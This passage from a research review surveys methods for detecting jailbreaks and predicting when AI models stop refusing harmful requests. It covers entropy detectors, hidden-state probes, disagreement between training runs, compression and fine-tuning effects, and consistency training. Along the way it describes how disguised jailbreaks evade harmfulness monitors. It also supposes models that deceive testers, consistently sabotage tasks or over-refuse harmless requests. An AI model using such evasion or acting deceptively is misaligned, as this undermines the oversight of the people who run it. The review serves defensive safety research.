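The labels therefore probably explain much of the failure in *The Consistency Confound*. But relabelling doesn't completely fix the score, because an attack that works every time also has low variation. An operator may still want to know about refused attempts, for instance to find users who keep trying, but counting each user's refusals would do that more directly.

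Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, concentrated on attacks that the model answers, and found the opposite pattern. They generate only ten tokens of a single answer and compute

$$\text{TokenSAR} = -\sum_i w_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$, and the weight $w_i$ reflects how much the sentence's meaning changes without that token. Scores were clearly higher for jailbreaks than for harmless requests or plain harmful ones, on several versions of Llama, Vicuna, Falcon, DeepSeek and Mistral. They expected plain harmful requests to score low because alignment makes the model sure of its refusal, which fits the consistency confound.

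However, their comparison is flawed because some of the jailbreaks scatter random colour names through the request or ask the model to play a villain, and the harmless prompts contain nothing similar. Odd text could make a model less certain even if the request were innocent. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, showed how much such a mismatch can matter for a different detector. Its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89 when they put only the harmful prompts into a code such as base64, and fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 when they encoded the harmless prompts as well. A fair test of TokenSAR would add colour names and villain personas to the harmless prompts too.

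### What a few more samples reveal

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, sampled one to five answers to each JailbreakBench prompt from four small models (DistilGPT-2, two Qwen 2.5 models and a Gemma model). They counted an attack as successful if any answer to the prompt was harmful. The success rate rose with the number of answers, but most of the increase came by the third, so they recommend about three samples per prompt.

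The expected gain from the $k$th answer is the average of $p(1-p)^{k-1}$ over the prompts, where $p$ is each prompt's failure rate. This gain shrinks as $k$ grows whatever the failure rates are, so the flattening doesn't mean that three samples find most of the weaknesses. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per request and found far more weak requests than a single answer had shown. The Gemma result also rests on only four successes, from three answers per prompt.

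Luo and Gowda also tested whether disagreement between answers could reveal attacks. They used a simplified version of the detector in *NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025), which compares answers using a score sensitive to negation and flags the anomalous ones. Sleem and colleagues had reported that the score captures meaningful differences between successful and unsuccessful attacks. In Luo and Gowda's tests, the simplified detector caught more attacks than a classifier based on word frequencies, but it raised so many false alarms that few of its flags were correct. On the better-aligned models, ordinary variation in harmless answers obscured the signal.

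The reverse of the consistency confound makes the alarm's problem worse. A request for a short story has many good answers, so answers to harmless prompts can vary widely in meaning, while answers to refused attacks barely vary. Grouping answers only by whether they refuse would remove most of the false alarms from stories, but it would still miss attacks that always work.

The word-frequency classifier wasn't a good alternative either. On Gemma its AUROC was 0.670, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which reflects how many flags are correct, was only 0.051, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. Its most heavily weighted phrases included "start by" and "here are", which also appear in polite refusals that list helpful resources.

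### Entropy trends inside the network

A different approach avoids sampling altogether by measuring the model's uncertainty while it reads the prompt. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, use the *logit lens*, a technique that takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer and converts it straight into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They compute the entropy $H_t$ at each position $t$ of the prompt and ask how often it moves in a given direction. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, their best score on two of the three models is

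$$\text{monotonicity} = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-2}\mathbf{1}\big[d\,(H_{t+1}-H_t)>0\big],$$

which is the share of steps in the direction $d$ that harmful prompts tend to take. For Llama and Qwen this direction is down, and for Gemma it is up.

At a layer about 69% of the way through each network, the researchers compared harmful requests from three test sets with two sets of ordinary harmless prompts. They then repeated the comparison with JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, whose topics and wording resemble those of harmful ones.

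| Model | AUROC, ordinary harmless prompts | AUROC, harmless prompts resembling attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the score ranks harmless prompts as more suspicious than harmful ones. One harmless prompt in the harder set asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. An alarm that flagged such questions ahead of real attacks would be useless on a service where people often ask about medicine, crime or security.

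Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend at intermediate layers is more informative than averages or the final layer. Their results support this for averages at the intermediate layer, where mean entropy on Llama scored only 0.663. But their appendix gives 0.912 for mean entropy at Llama's final layer, close to the best trend score. The highest entropy at the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine words, scored 0.930. (The appendix contains no value below 0.5, so each measure was probably scored in whichever direction worked better, which would inflate the results.) The first-layer result suggests that the sets differ in wording or length, but Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with such simple features to future work.

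The experiment also doesn't test the idea of a conflict between compliance and refusal. The harmful prompts were mostly plain requests, and nobody checked how the models would have answered them. The Llama and Gemma versions were base models, which have had no refusal training, so learned refusal can't have raised or lowered their entropy.

### Single-pass probes and the difference between harm and success

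Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled answers in advance, grouped them by meaning and computed an entropy that takes safety into account. They then trained a small neural network to predict the result from the hidden states just before the answer begins, so the probe needs only a single pass. On Llama 3.2 3B, with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7%.

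Such figures would still mean many false alarms in live traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the probe misclassifies 3.3% of attacks and 3.3% of other prompts, only about 3% of its flags are correct. The entropy's contribution is also unclear, because a probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly without it. Luo and colleagues trained a detector only to recognise harmful prompts, and it scored 0.985.

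Luo and colleagues then tested whether such a detector also predicts which attacks will work. The detector measures how strongly parts of Llama 3.1 8B attend to a short marker in the system prompt. They wrapped each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests in one of five jailbreak templates, which raised the number that got a harmful answer from 5 to 27. The detector still separated wrapped harmful requests from wrapped harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.803. But its AUROC for predicting which wrapped harmful requests would succeed was 0.220, so the attacks that worked usually scored as less harmful than those that failed.

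When used as a filter with a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts, the detector blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. This reduced harmful answers from 27 to 23, but 35% of the attacks it let through succeeded, compared with 27% of all attacks.

A likely reason is that the model's refusals and the detector depend on the same internal signals of harmfulness, so a disguise that prevents refusal also prevents detection. The result held when Luo and colleagues sampled five answers to each request at temperature 1 instead of using one greedy answer, with the AUROC staying between 0.20 and 0.25. Across 23 combinations of models, attacks and judges, including this one, the AUROC was clearly below chance in 12 and clearly above it in none. But many of these combinations reuse the same requests, and Luo and colleagues estimate that they amount to only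 about 2.5 independent tests.

A reversed score can still be informative. An evaluator who already knows that a set of requests is harmful could treat a *low* harmfulness score as the warning, which would give an AUROC of 0.78 on these data. An operator can't do this with live traffic, because most prompts with low scores are harmless.

Training a classifier on whether attacks succeeded works better. Luo and colleagues did this with the same internal measurements and got an AUROC of 0.930 on requests the classifier had not seen, 0.875 on an unfamiliar template, and 0.725 on a more varied collection of jailbreaks. The hidden states therefore contain information about success before the model writes anything, but a probe has to learn it from outcomes.

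### The cost of waiting for more answers

Sampling is slow as well as expensive. A service that compares five complete answers has to hold back its reply until all of them are finished, or the user may read a harmful one first. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and a typical answer has 300 tokens, the user waits about 6 seconds when the service generates the answers in parallel, and about 30 seconds when it generates them one after another.

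| Alarm | Extra computation per prompt | Delay before the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Five complete answers | four more answers, and the comparison | about 6 seconds |
| TokenSAR on ten tokens | a small model that weighs each token | about 0.2 seconds, plus the weighing |
| Entropy trend at one layer | about 7% of the pass over the prompt | very little |
| Probe on hidden states | almost none | almost none |

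The 7% is an estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, whose large vocabulary makes the logit lens fairly compute-intensive. Reading all eight layers that Nikolenko and colleagues examined would add about 60%. Yigit and colleagues put the saving from their probe at a factor of 100 compared with defences that sample repeatedly. The single-pass methods need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an interface usually can't use them. For models that reason at length before replying, the delay from sampling could grow to minutes.

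An operator could run a probe on every prompt and sample more answers only for those it flags. If it flagged 5% of prompts, sampling four more answers to each would add an average of only 0.2 answers per prompt. But the extra sampling can't catch attacks that the first stage misses, and the harmfulness filter of Luo and colleagues missed 23 of the 27 that worked. A probe trained to predict whether attacks work would be a better first stage. To train it, the operator could sample many answers to known attacks in advance and use how often each attack works as its label. Each live prompt would then need only a single pass.

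## Predicting behaviour under distribution shift and after retraining

Repeated sampling estimates the probabilities of one model's responses to given prompts. Distribution shift changes the prompts and retraining replaces the model, so these probabilities are not enough to predict behaviour after either. Differences between models trained separately in the same way are more informative for such predictions.

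### Variation within one model and between several

Suppose a developer uses only English examples to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The examples fit two rules equally well: refuse requests for harmful help, or refuse requests that contain certain English words. One training run might produce a model that roughly follows the first rule, and another a model that roughly follows the second. Both models would refuse a harmful English request in 100 samples out of 100, but if a tester translated the request into Hindi, the first would still refuse and the second would comply.

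Disagreement between the two models shows what the training data left undetermined, which matters most when later inputs differ from those data. Repeated samples from one model can't show this, because they all come from the rule its training run happened to learn.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted test images in 16 ways at five intensities and checked whether image classifiers stayed *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration got worse as the distortion grew. The standard remedy, adjusting the confidence on ordinary held-out images, worked for similar images but not for heavily distorted ones. Under strong distortion, averaging separately trained networks gave better calibration than any other method tested, including running a single network many times with dropout, which was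 the closest to repeated sampling. Five networks gave most of the benefit, and a single larger network didn't reproduce it.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Researchers can also estimate a model's error rate from how often two training runs disagree. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained the same image classifier twice on the same data, changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples. They counted how often the two networks disagreed on new images, which requires no labels. The error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

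They also proved that the two rates are equal on average if the collection of possible training runs is calibrated as a whole. In the simplest case, let $q_k$ be the share of runs that assign an image to class $k$. Calibration means that class $k$ is correct for a share $q_k$ of such images, so

$$P(\text{two runs disagree}) = 1-\sum_k q_k^2 = P(\text{a run is wrong}).$$

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is where the estimate would be most useful. They also showed that checking calibration on new data requires the labels the method was meant to do without. The method did work under some shifts, however. When Jiang and colleagues tested pretrained networks across photos, art, cartoons and sketches, disagreement roughly equalled test error for all but three combinations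 of training and test style.

Refusals violate the condition because a plainly harmful request has only one right answer. If a share $q$ of the runs comply, the error rate is $q$, but two runs disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. The same disagreement formula applies to repeated samples from one model. With $q=0.9$, two runs disagree 18% of the time, while the error rate is 90%.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a method that doesn't need calibration. They measured how often pairs of networks agreed on the original test images and on shifted ones. For many shifts, the networks' accuracies followed a straight line after a transformation,

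$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{original}})+b,$$

and the agreement rates followed a line with nearly the same $a$ and $b$. An evaluator can therefore fit the line to agreement, without labels, and use it to convert a known accuracy into a forecast. On a new version of the CIFAR-10 image test, the agreement line turns an accuracy of 95% into a forecast of 88.6%, and the line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%. For images of cancer tissue, neither relation was linear. That failure does little harm, because the evaluator can see it from the agreement rates alone.

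For language models, whether the method works depends on how the models come to differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* tested it in 2024 on versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 fine-tuned for text classification and question answering. The method worked when each run began with a different random output layer, or when the runs started from different pretrained models. When runs from one base model differed only in the order of their training examples, they agreed on shifted data almost as often as on the original data, even though their accuracy had fallen. The method was also unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, and the tests did not cover long answers.

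More recent work on language models uses disagreement to judge single answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, pass one model's answer to a second model and compute how improbable the answer is under the second model. This can expose errors that the first model makes with full confidence. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) examines whether disagreement between compressed copies of a small model shows that a particular answer is wrong. Both papers study whether answers are correct and do not forecast refusals.

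Evaluators of refusals also have less need for label-free methods, because they already know that the model should refuse a plainly harmful request. If they expect users to write in Hindi, or to put 50 pages of text before a request, they can translate or lengthen the prompts and count the refusals. A forecast is more valuable for changes that nobody can test yet, such as the next version of the model.

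### Whether identically trained models share weaknesses

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how well a profile of weaknesses carries over from one training run to another. They started with 75 public base models of 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 *data recipes* (ways of selecting, filtering and mixing text) with three random seeds per recipe. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models. Each of these models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times at temperature 1, and a judge model labelled the refusals.

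They then correlated the non-refusal rates of every pair of models across prompts. A rate from 20 answers is noisy, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, they divided each correlation $r$ by the reliabilities of the two models,

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}},$$

where they estimated each reliability $\rho$ by comparing the model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones.

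| | Same pretraining run, new safety-training seed | New pretraining run, same data | New pretraining run, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of non-refusal rates | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Prompts that nearly always work on one model and also on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Best of 91 attack templates stays best | 67% | 27% | – |
| A template's lead of 10 to 20 points reverses | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

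The squared correlation is the share of the variation between prompts in one model's rates that another model's rates explain. It was 97% after new safety training, 66% after a new pretraining run, and 61% when the data also changed. These three conditions ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes, and a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by similar amounts in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters.

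Repeating the pretraining with the same seed hardly helps. Chang and colleagues did this twice for one base model, and the correlation was only 0.844. Small differences in the order of arithmetic on the processors evidently made the runs diverge. The weaknesses are so specific to a run that 50 random prompts were usually enough to identify which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from.

Much still carries over between pretraining runs. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run on the same data. Some jailbreak templates are strong against every model, and some requests are easy to get answered. When Chang and colleagues subtracted those general effects, the correlation advantage of sharing a pretraining run grew from 0.21 to 0.53. Runs therefore differ most in how particular templates combine with particular requests.

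The judge is the main weakness of the evidence. It classified 52.8% of the answers as non-refusals, and an audit lowered this to 27.8%. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. With their labels, the correlation was again higher within a pretraining run than between runs, by 0.16, compared with 0.20 with the judge's labels. The interval around 0.16 runs from 0.04 to 0.29, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

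A developer who repeats safety training on the same base model can probably reuse the old profile to decide what to test first. After a new pretraining run, the old profile is still a reasonable guide to which prompts are generally risky, but the developer should rank the attacks again. The figure of 0.984 is probably a best case, because the new seed changed only the order of the training examples, and real updates usually change the examples themselves.

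These results concern the non-refusal rate, and Chang and colleagues don't test whether variation adds anything to it. Their data might allow that test across training runs, because they have released the judge's labels for each prompt and the full prompt set includes 1,240 plain harmful requests, which probably cover many of the requests inside the jailbreaks.

### Which decisions change under compression

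Quantisation rounds a model's weights without further training. If this shifts each margin as a rewording does in the margin model, a decision with margin $m$ changes with probability $\Phi(-m/s)$. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests this formula on reward models, which score answers during training, and uses the difference between two answers' scores as the margin. Across 30 combinations of model and compression method, 89% to 100% of the changed decisions had a margin below $2s$. The formula was less accurate for language models acting as judges. In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did.

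Other work also finds that compressing a model is more likely to change its uncertain decisions. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that one model was less than 70% confident on 16% of the questions before compression, and that those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed decisions, depending on the compression method. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compressed models and tested them for social bias. They report that up to 21% of the answers changed between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same, and that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

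Margins predict which answers compression will change only if the compression is mild. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), which covers image and text classifiers, margins predicted the changed answers with an AUROC of 0.90 or more when compression preserved accuracy. When compression changed a large share of the answers, confident answers changed too, and the margin was no longer a useful predictor.

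The same pattern seems to hold for refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites an experiment by Razan and Shivam in which 4-bit compression broke the refusals with the smallest first-token margins. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis when weights change, although Razan and Shivam read the margins from token probabilities instead of sampling answers.

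But a decision near the boundary can change in either direction. Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, compression lowered Llama 3.2 3B's compliance rate from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also made Qwen 2.5 3B more likely to continue a harmful answer that Kaya had started for it, raising the rate from 18.0% to 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

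To test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random noise. The average effect was close to zero in both models. Reversing the sign of every rounding error seemed to reverse the effects. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the particular rounding errors, and two compressed copies of one model can move in different directions. A variation score measured on the original is the same for both copies, so it can suggest which refusals to recheck but can't predict whether a copy will be less safe overall.

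### Which models lose their refusals in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model much more, and consistent refusals beforehand do little to prevent this. The models that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned had previously refused almost every harmful request, so repeated sampling would have shown little variation in whether they refused.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) gives the probability that each of five models opens its answer with a refusal, before and after training on harmful examples. The probabilities ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 before training and from 0.03 to 0.07 after. In log-odds, the model most likely to refuse before training must have shifted by at least 5.0, and the model least likely to refuse by at most 3.6. These figures are rough because they come from averages over requests, but they suggest that the models with larger margins also shifted more. The margin model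 ranks fragility badly when this happens.

A model's behaviour after fine-tuning depends partly on chance during training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on harmless instructions, repeating each run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama 3.2 1B trained on the same data fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests. Sampling noise alone would usually produce a range of less than 5 points. All five copies started from the same weights, so no score measured before fine-tuning could have predicted the differences between them.

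The training data matter even more. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers in the training data with the model's own answers to the same questions, the model lost much less of its safety. A forecast based only on the original model would not account for this difference. The outcome is also hard to measure consistently. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and the judge.

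Variation might predict which requests a model will stop refusing first, even if it can't predict how many refusals the model will lose overall. To test this, an evaluator would sample several responses to each request before fine-tuning, then train several copies with different seeds and check whether more of the copies comply with the requests whose responses varied more. No one appears to have published such a test.

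### Rising variance before a tipping point

Fraser and colleagues also found that repeated runs of the safety test generally varied more after fine-tuning than before it. The variation grew along with the damage. In 2009, Scheffer and colleagues set out a theory of systems in which variation grows *before* an abrupt change, such as the collapse of an ecosystem.

The mechanism is *critical slowing down*. As *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) explains, a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If $x$ is the distance from equilibrium, $\lambda$ the rate of recovery and $\sigma$ the strength of the random disturbances $W$, a simple model is

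$$dx = -\lambda x\,dt + \sigma\,dW, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}.$$

When the recovery rate halves, the variance doubles. Successive measurements also resemble each other more, because each disturbance lasts longer.

The warning works only if the system approaches the tipping point gradually, its recovery rate falls towards zero on the way, and the disturbances stay about equally strong. The system also has to be measured often enough to show the trend. A sudden large shock can push a system over without any warning. Even in ecology the signals don't always work. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) cites a study that, according to its title, found they have limited applicability to lake data.

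Repeated sampling of a finished model doesn't fit this theory. The samples are independent and the weights are fixed, so the model has no disturbance to recover from. A model in training is a closer match, because its weights move from step to step with some randomness.

When a model shifts from refusing to complying, the variance of that yes/no outcome peaks at the halfway point, whether or not the model recovers more slowly from disturbances. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports a similar peak in the length of a model's solutions to reasoning problems, but it coincided with a sudden jump in accuracy, so it wasn't an early warning. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) found critical slowing down in partly trained models, but in the statistics of the words they generated. No published study appears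 to have tested whether variation in refusals rises across training checkpoints before the refusals collapse.

Such a test would need closely spaced checkpoints. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives a heuristic argument that if a single layer determines refusal, different prompts have similar margins and so fail at about the same time. Suppose every prompt starts with a margin of 7 and each training step lowers it by 1. The chance of at least one non-refusal in twenty samples of a prompt would be 2% at the start and 62% after four steps, and the model would reach the refusal boundary after seven. An evaluator who tested every step would get a few steps' warning, but one who tested every tenth step would see nothing until the refusals had collapsed. A count of non-refusals would give the same warning as the variance.

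## Failures that are consistent and show no variation

Repeated sampling measures only how consistent a behaviour is. A model that agrees with every mistaken belief its user states will therefore look perfectly stable, and so will one that sabotages a certain kind of task every time. Some of the most worrying failures would be this consistent, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal usually has little reason to act at random.

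### Splitting error into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separate consistent failures from erratic ones. The simplest version scores each run by its squared distance from the correct result. Averaged over many runs of one question,

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

The bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. The variance is the average squared distance between single runs and the model's own average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance over a set of questions $i$:

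$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}.$$

At 0 every error is consistent, and at 1 the errors come entirely from variation between runs.

Error-incoherence can be applied to refusals by scoring a harmful answer as 1 and a refusal, the correct result, as 0. If the model answers request $i$ harmfully with probability $p_i$, the error is $p_i$, the squared bias is $p_i^2$ and the variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Error-incoherence is then $1-\sum p_i^2/\sum p_i$, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure does not recur when the same prompt is run again.

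Suppose an erratic model and a consistent model each receive 100 harmful requests. The erratic model has a 10% chance of failing on each request, while the consistent model always fails on ten of them and never on the other 90.

| | Erratic model | Consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers overall | 10% | 10% |
| Squared bias | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.9 | 0 |
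| Requests with mixed results in 20 answers | 88 | 0 |
| Requests with a harmful answer in 20 attempts | 88 | 10 |
| Harmful results after a majority vote of five answers | 0.9% | 10% |

A variation score would flag only the erratic model. That model is weaker against a persistent user, but an operator could remove most of its failures by taking a majority vote over repeated samples. Voting would not remove the consistent model's failures, and anyone who knows the ten requests it fails on can exploit them every time.

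### Error-incoherence in reasoning models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, taking at least 30 answers per question in most experiments. The questions covered science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs that had to pass automatic tests (SWE-bench), and safety topics such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. On GPQA and MMLU they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between runs, so the variance there partly reflects sensitivity to the prompt. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a version of the decomposition based on probabilities instead of squared distances, and the different versions gave similar results.

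Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions in the coding tasks. Harder questions could explain this, so the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. The split controls for the question's difficulty, but on some questions, long arguments may be able to support a wider range of answers than short ones, which would produce the same pattern in any model.

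At least on the coding tasks, the trend doesn't follow simply from models making more mistakes on complex tasks, though an online commenter called it trivial for that reason. If a model failed every test 30% of the time instead of 10%, its failures would repeat more often and error-incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.7.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though those results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate the steps of a program that minimises a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

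In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an exception for cases where developers train for the wrong goal, because a more capable model will pursue that goal more consistently and bias will come to dominate.

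### Objections to the accident reading

The online post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a share of error doesn't show how much consistent misbehaviour there is. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of that model's error is incoherent, but the post argues that this is no reason to conclude that the model won't pursue harmful goals. A model with these numbers has almost no consistent error on the test, which is good news as far as the test goes. The objection is clearer with two models that both have a fair amount of error. A model with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.18 has an error-incoherence of 90%, while a model with 0.01 of each has an error-incoherence of only 50%, although it has half as much consistent error.

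The post also argues that the work assumes models don't deceive their testers. A deceptive model would keep its bias low during the test and misbehave later. Another commenter pointed out that variation can serve a purpose. A good poker player bluffs at random, so this measure would count much of their play as incoherent even if it helped them win.

A commenter defending the work argued that a highly capable system with the wrong goal should fail consistently, so erratic failures are some evidence that a system is not of this kind. This seems right for failures that testers can observe, but it doesn't help with failures that a model avoids during testing. One of the researchers, replying to the post, said that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency of errors across samples. The revised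 paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

The accident reading therefore gives only limited support to using variation as an early warning. If most failures of capable models are erratic, repeated sampling will expose many of them. But the experiments didn't measure refusals of harmful requests, and they don't estimate how many consistent failures repeated sampling would miss.

### Post-training makes answers more alike

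Training can also remove variation that an evaluator would have used. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. By their measure, the 16 answers were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers before *post-training* (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) and about 1.8 afterwards. The wording stayed at least as varied, so the loss was in the content.

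The training data seemed to determine when the loss occurred. A version trained on reasoning written by two other models lost 62% of the original diversity in supervised fine-tuning. A version with broader data was 38% below the original after that stage and lost another 23 percentage points in preference optimisation. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average. Turning off the reasoning didn't bring the diversity back. On one set of programming tasks, about 62% of the loss came from removing wrong solutions, which was an improvement.

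Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that for 40% of 790 TruthfulQA questions, all ten samples fell into a single meaning group, so any uncertainty score based on differences in meaning was useless for those questions. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered the share only to 38%. Average token entropy still carried a little information, with an AUROC of 0.603. On a smaller test, the single-group share was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3 14B and 28.5% for its post-trained version. The share was between 0.5% and 5.5% for the other model families, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the training recipe.

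Neither study measured refusals, but the consistency confound, in which uniform refusals hide attacks, is a similar problem. Less variation in refusals can be an improvement. If a model's failure rate on a request falls from 5% to 0.015%, a user who repeats the request will succeed far less often.

The same fall in the failure rate need not protect against rewording, however. Suppose training triples every difference in log-odds, including both the refusal margins and the shifts that rewordings cause. A margin of 2.9 becomes 8.8, which lowers the failure rate from 5% to 0.015% and the chance of seeing a failure in 20 samples from 64% to 0.3%. Repeated sampling now gives almost no warning, but just as many rewordings push the model past the refusal boundary, because the shifts have grown by the same factor as the margin.

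### Rewarding confident refusals

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, reduce uncertainty on purpose. They recorded how four small Llama and Qwen models responded to 1,000 jailbreak attempts and found that refusals had lower average token entropy than harmful answers. In Llama 3.1 8B the averages were 0.48 and 1.16. Their training method uses this gap in place of safety labels:

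1. **Sample.** The model writes several answers to an unlabelled prompt.
2. **Reward.** Each answer gets a reward equal to minus its average token entropy.
3. **Compare.** Training strengthens the answers whose reward is above the group's average and weakens the rest.

After training on 15,000 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of resisting attacks from 20 kinds of jailbreak rose from 84.3% to 99.1%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 82.8% to 99.9%. When Shen and colleagues reversed the reward, Llama's rate fell to 72.1%, and random rewards barely changed it, so the entropy signal mattered. The two Qwen models resisted an attack that searched for weaknesses in each trained model only 71% to 89% of the time. Still, this is good evidence that training a model to be more certain can make it harder to jailbreak.

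The method depends on the model already being surer of its refusals than of its harmful answers. This is true on average, but the entropies of the two overlap considerably. If they were roughly normally distributed, the reported gaps would mean that a random harmful answer has higher entropy than a random refusal in only 66% to 76% of pairs, depending on the model. In the other pairs, the harmful answer would get the higher reward. The method could therefore make a model more harmful on the kinds of request where it is confident in its harmful answers. Shen and colleagues also found that pushing entropy down too far made models refuse innocent questions.

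An evaluator would learn less from a model's entropy after a developer had trained the model to lower it. Low entropy would then partly reflect that training, and not only how firmly the model had learned to refuse.

### Training for consistency across prompts

*Consistency training* teaches a model to behave the same way across situations whose differences should not matter. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), the model answers a plain request, then learns to give the same answer when a jailbreak or a user's mistaken opinion surrounds that request. *Activation consistency training* (ACT) instead brings the model's hidden states on the plain and altered prompts closer together.

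On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. BCT and ACT both reduced *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. However, BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. Averaged over two sets of such requests, the model answered 75.5% after BCT and 88.3% after ACT, although ACT stopped far fewer jailbreaks.

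This kind of consistency is more useful than agreement between repeated samples, because it reduces the shifts caused by changes in wording, which repeated sampling doesn't measure. But the method copies whatever the model does on the plain request, and Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe. For the jailbreak training, they kept only examples in which the model had refused the plain request.

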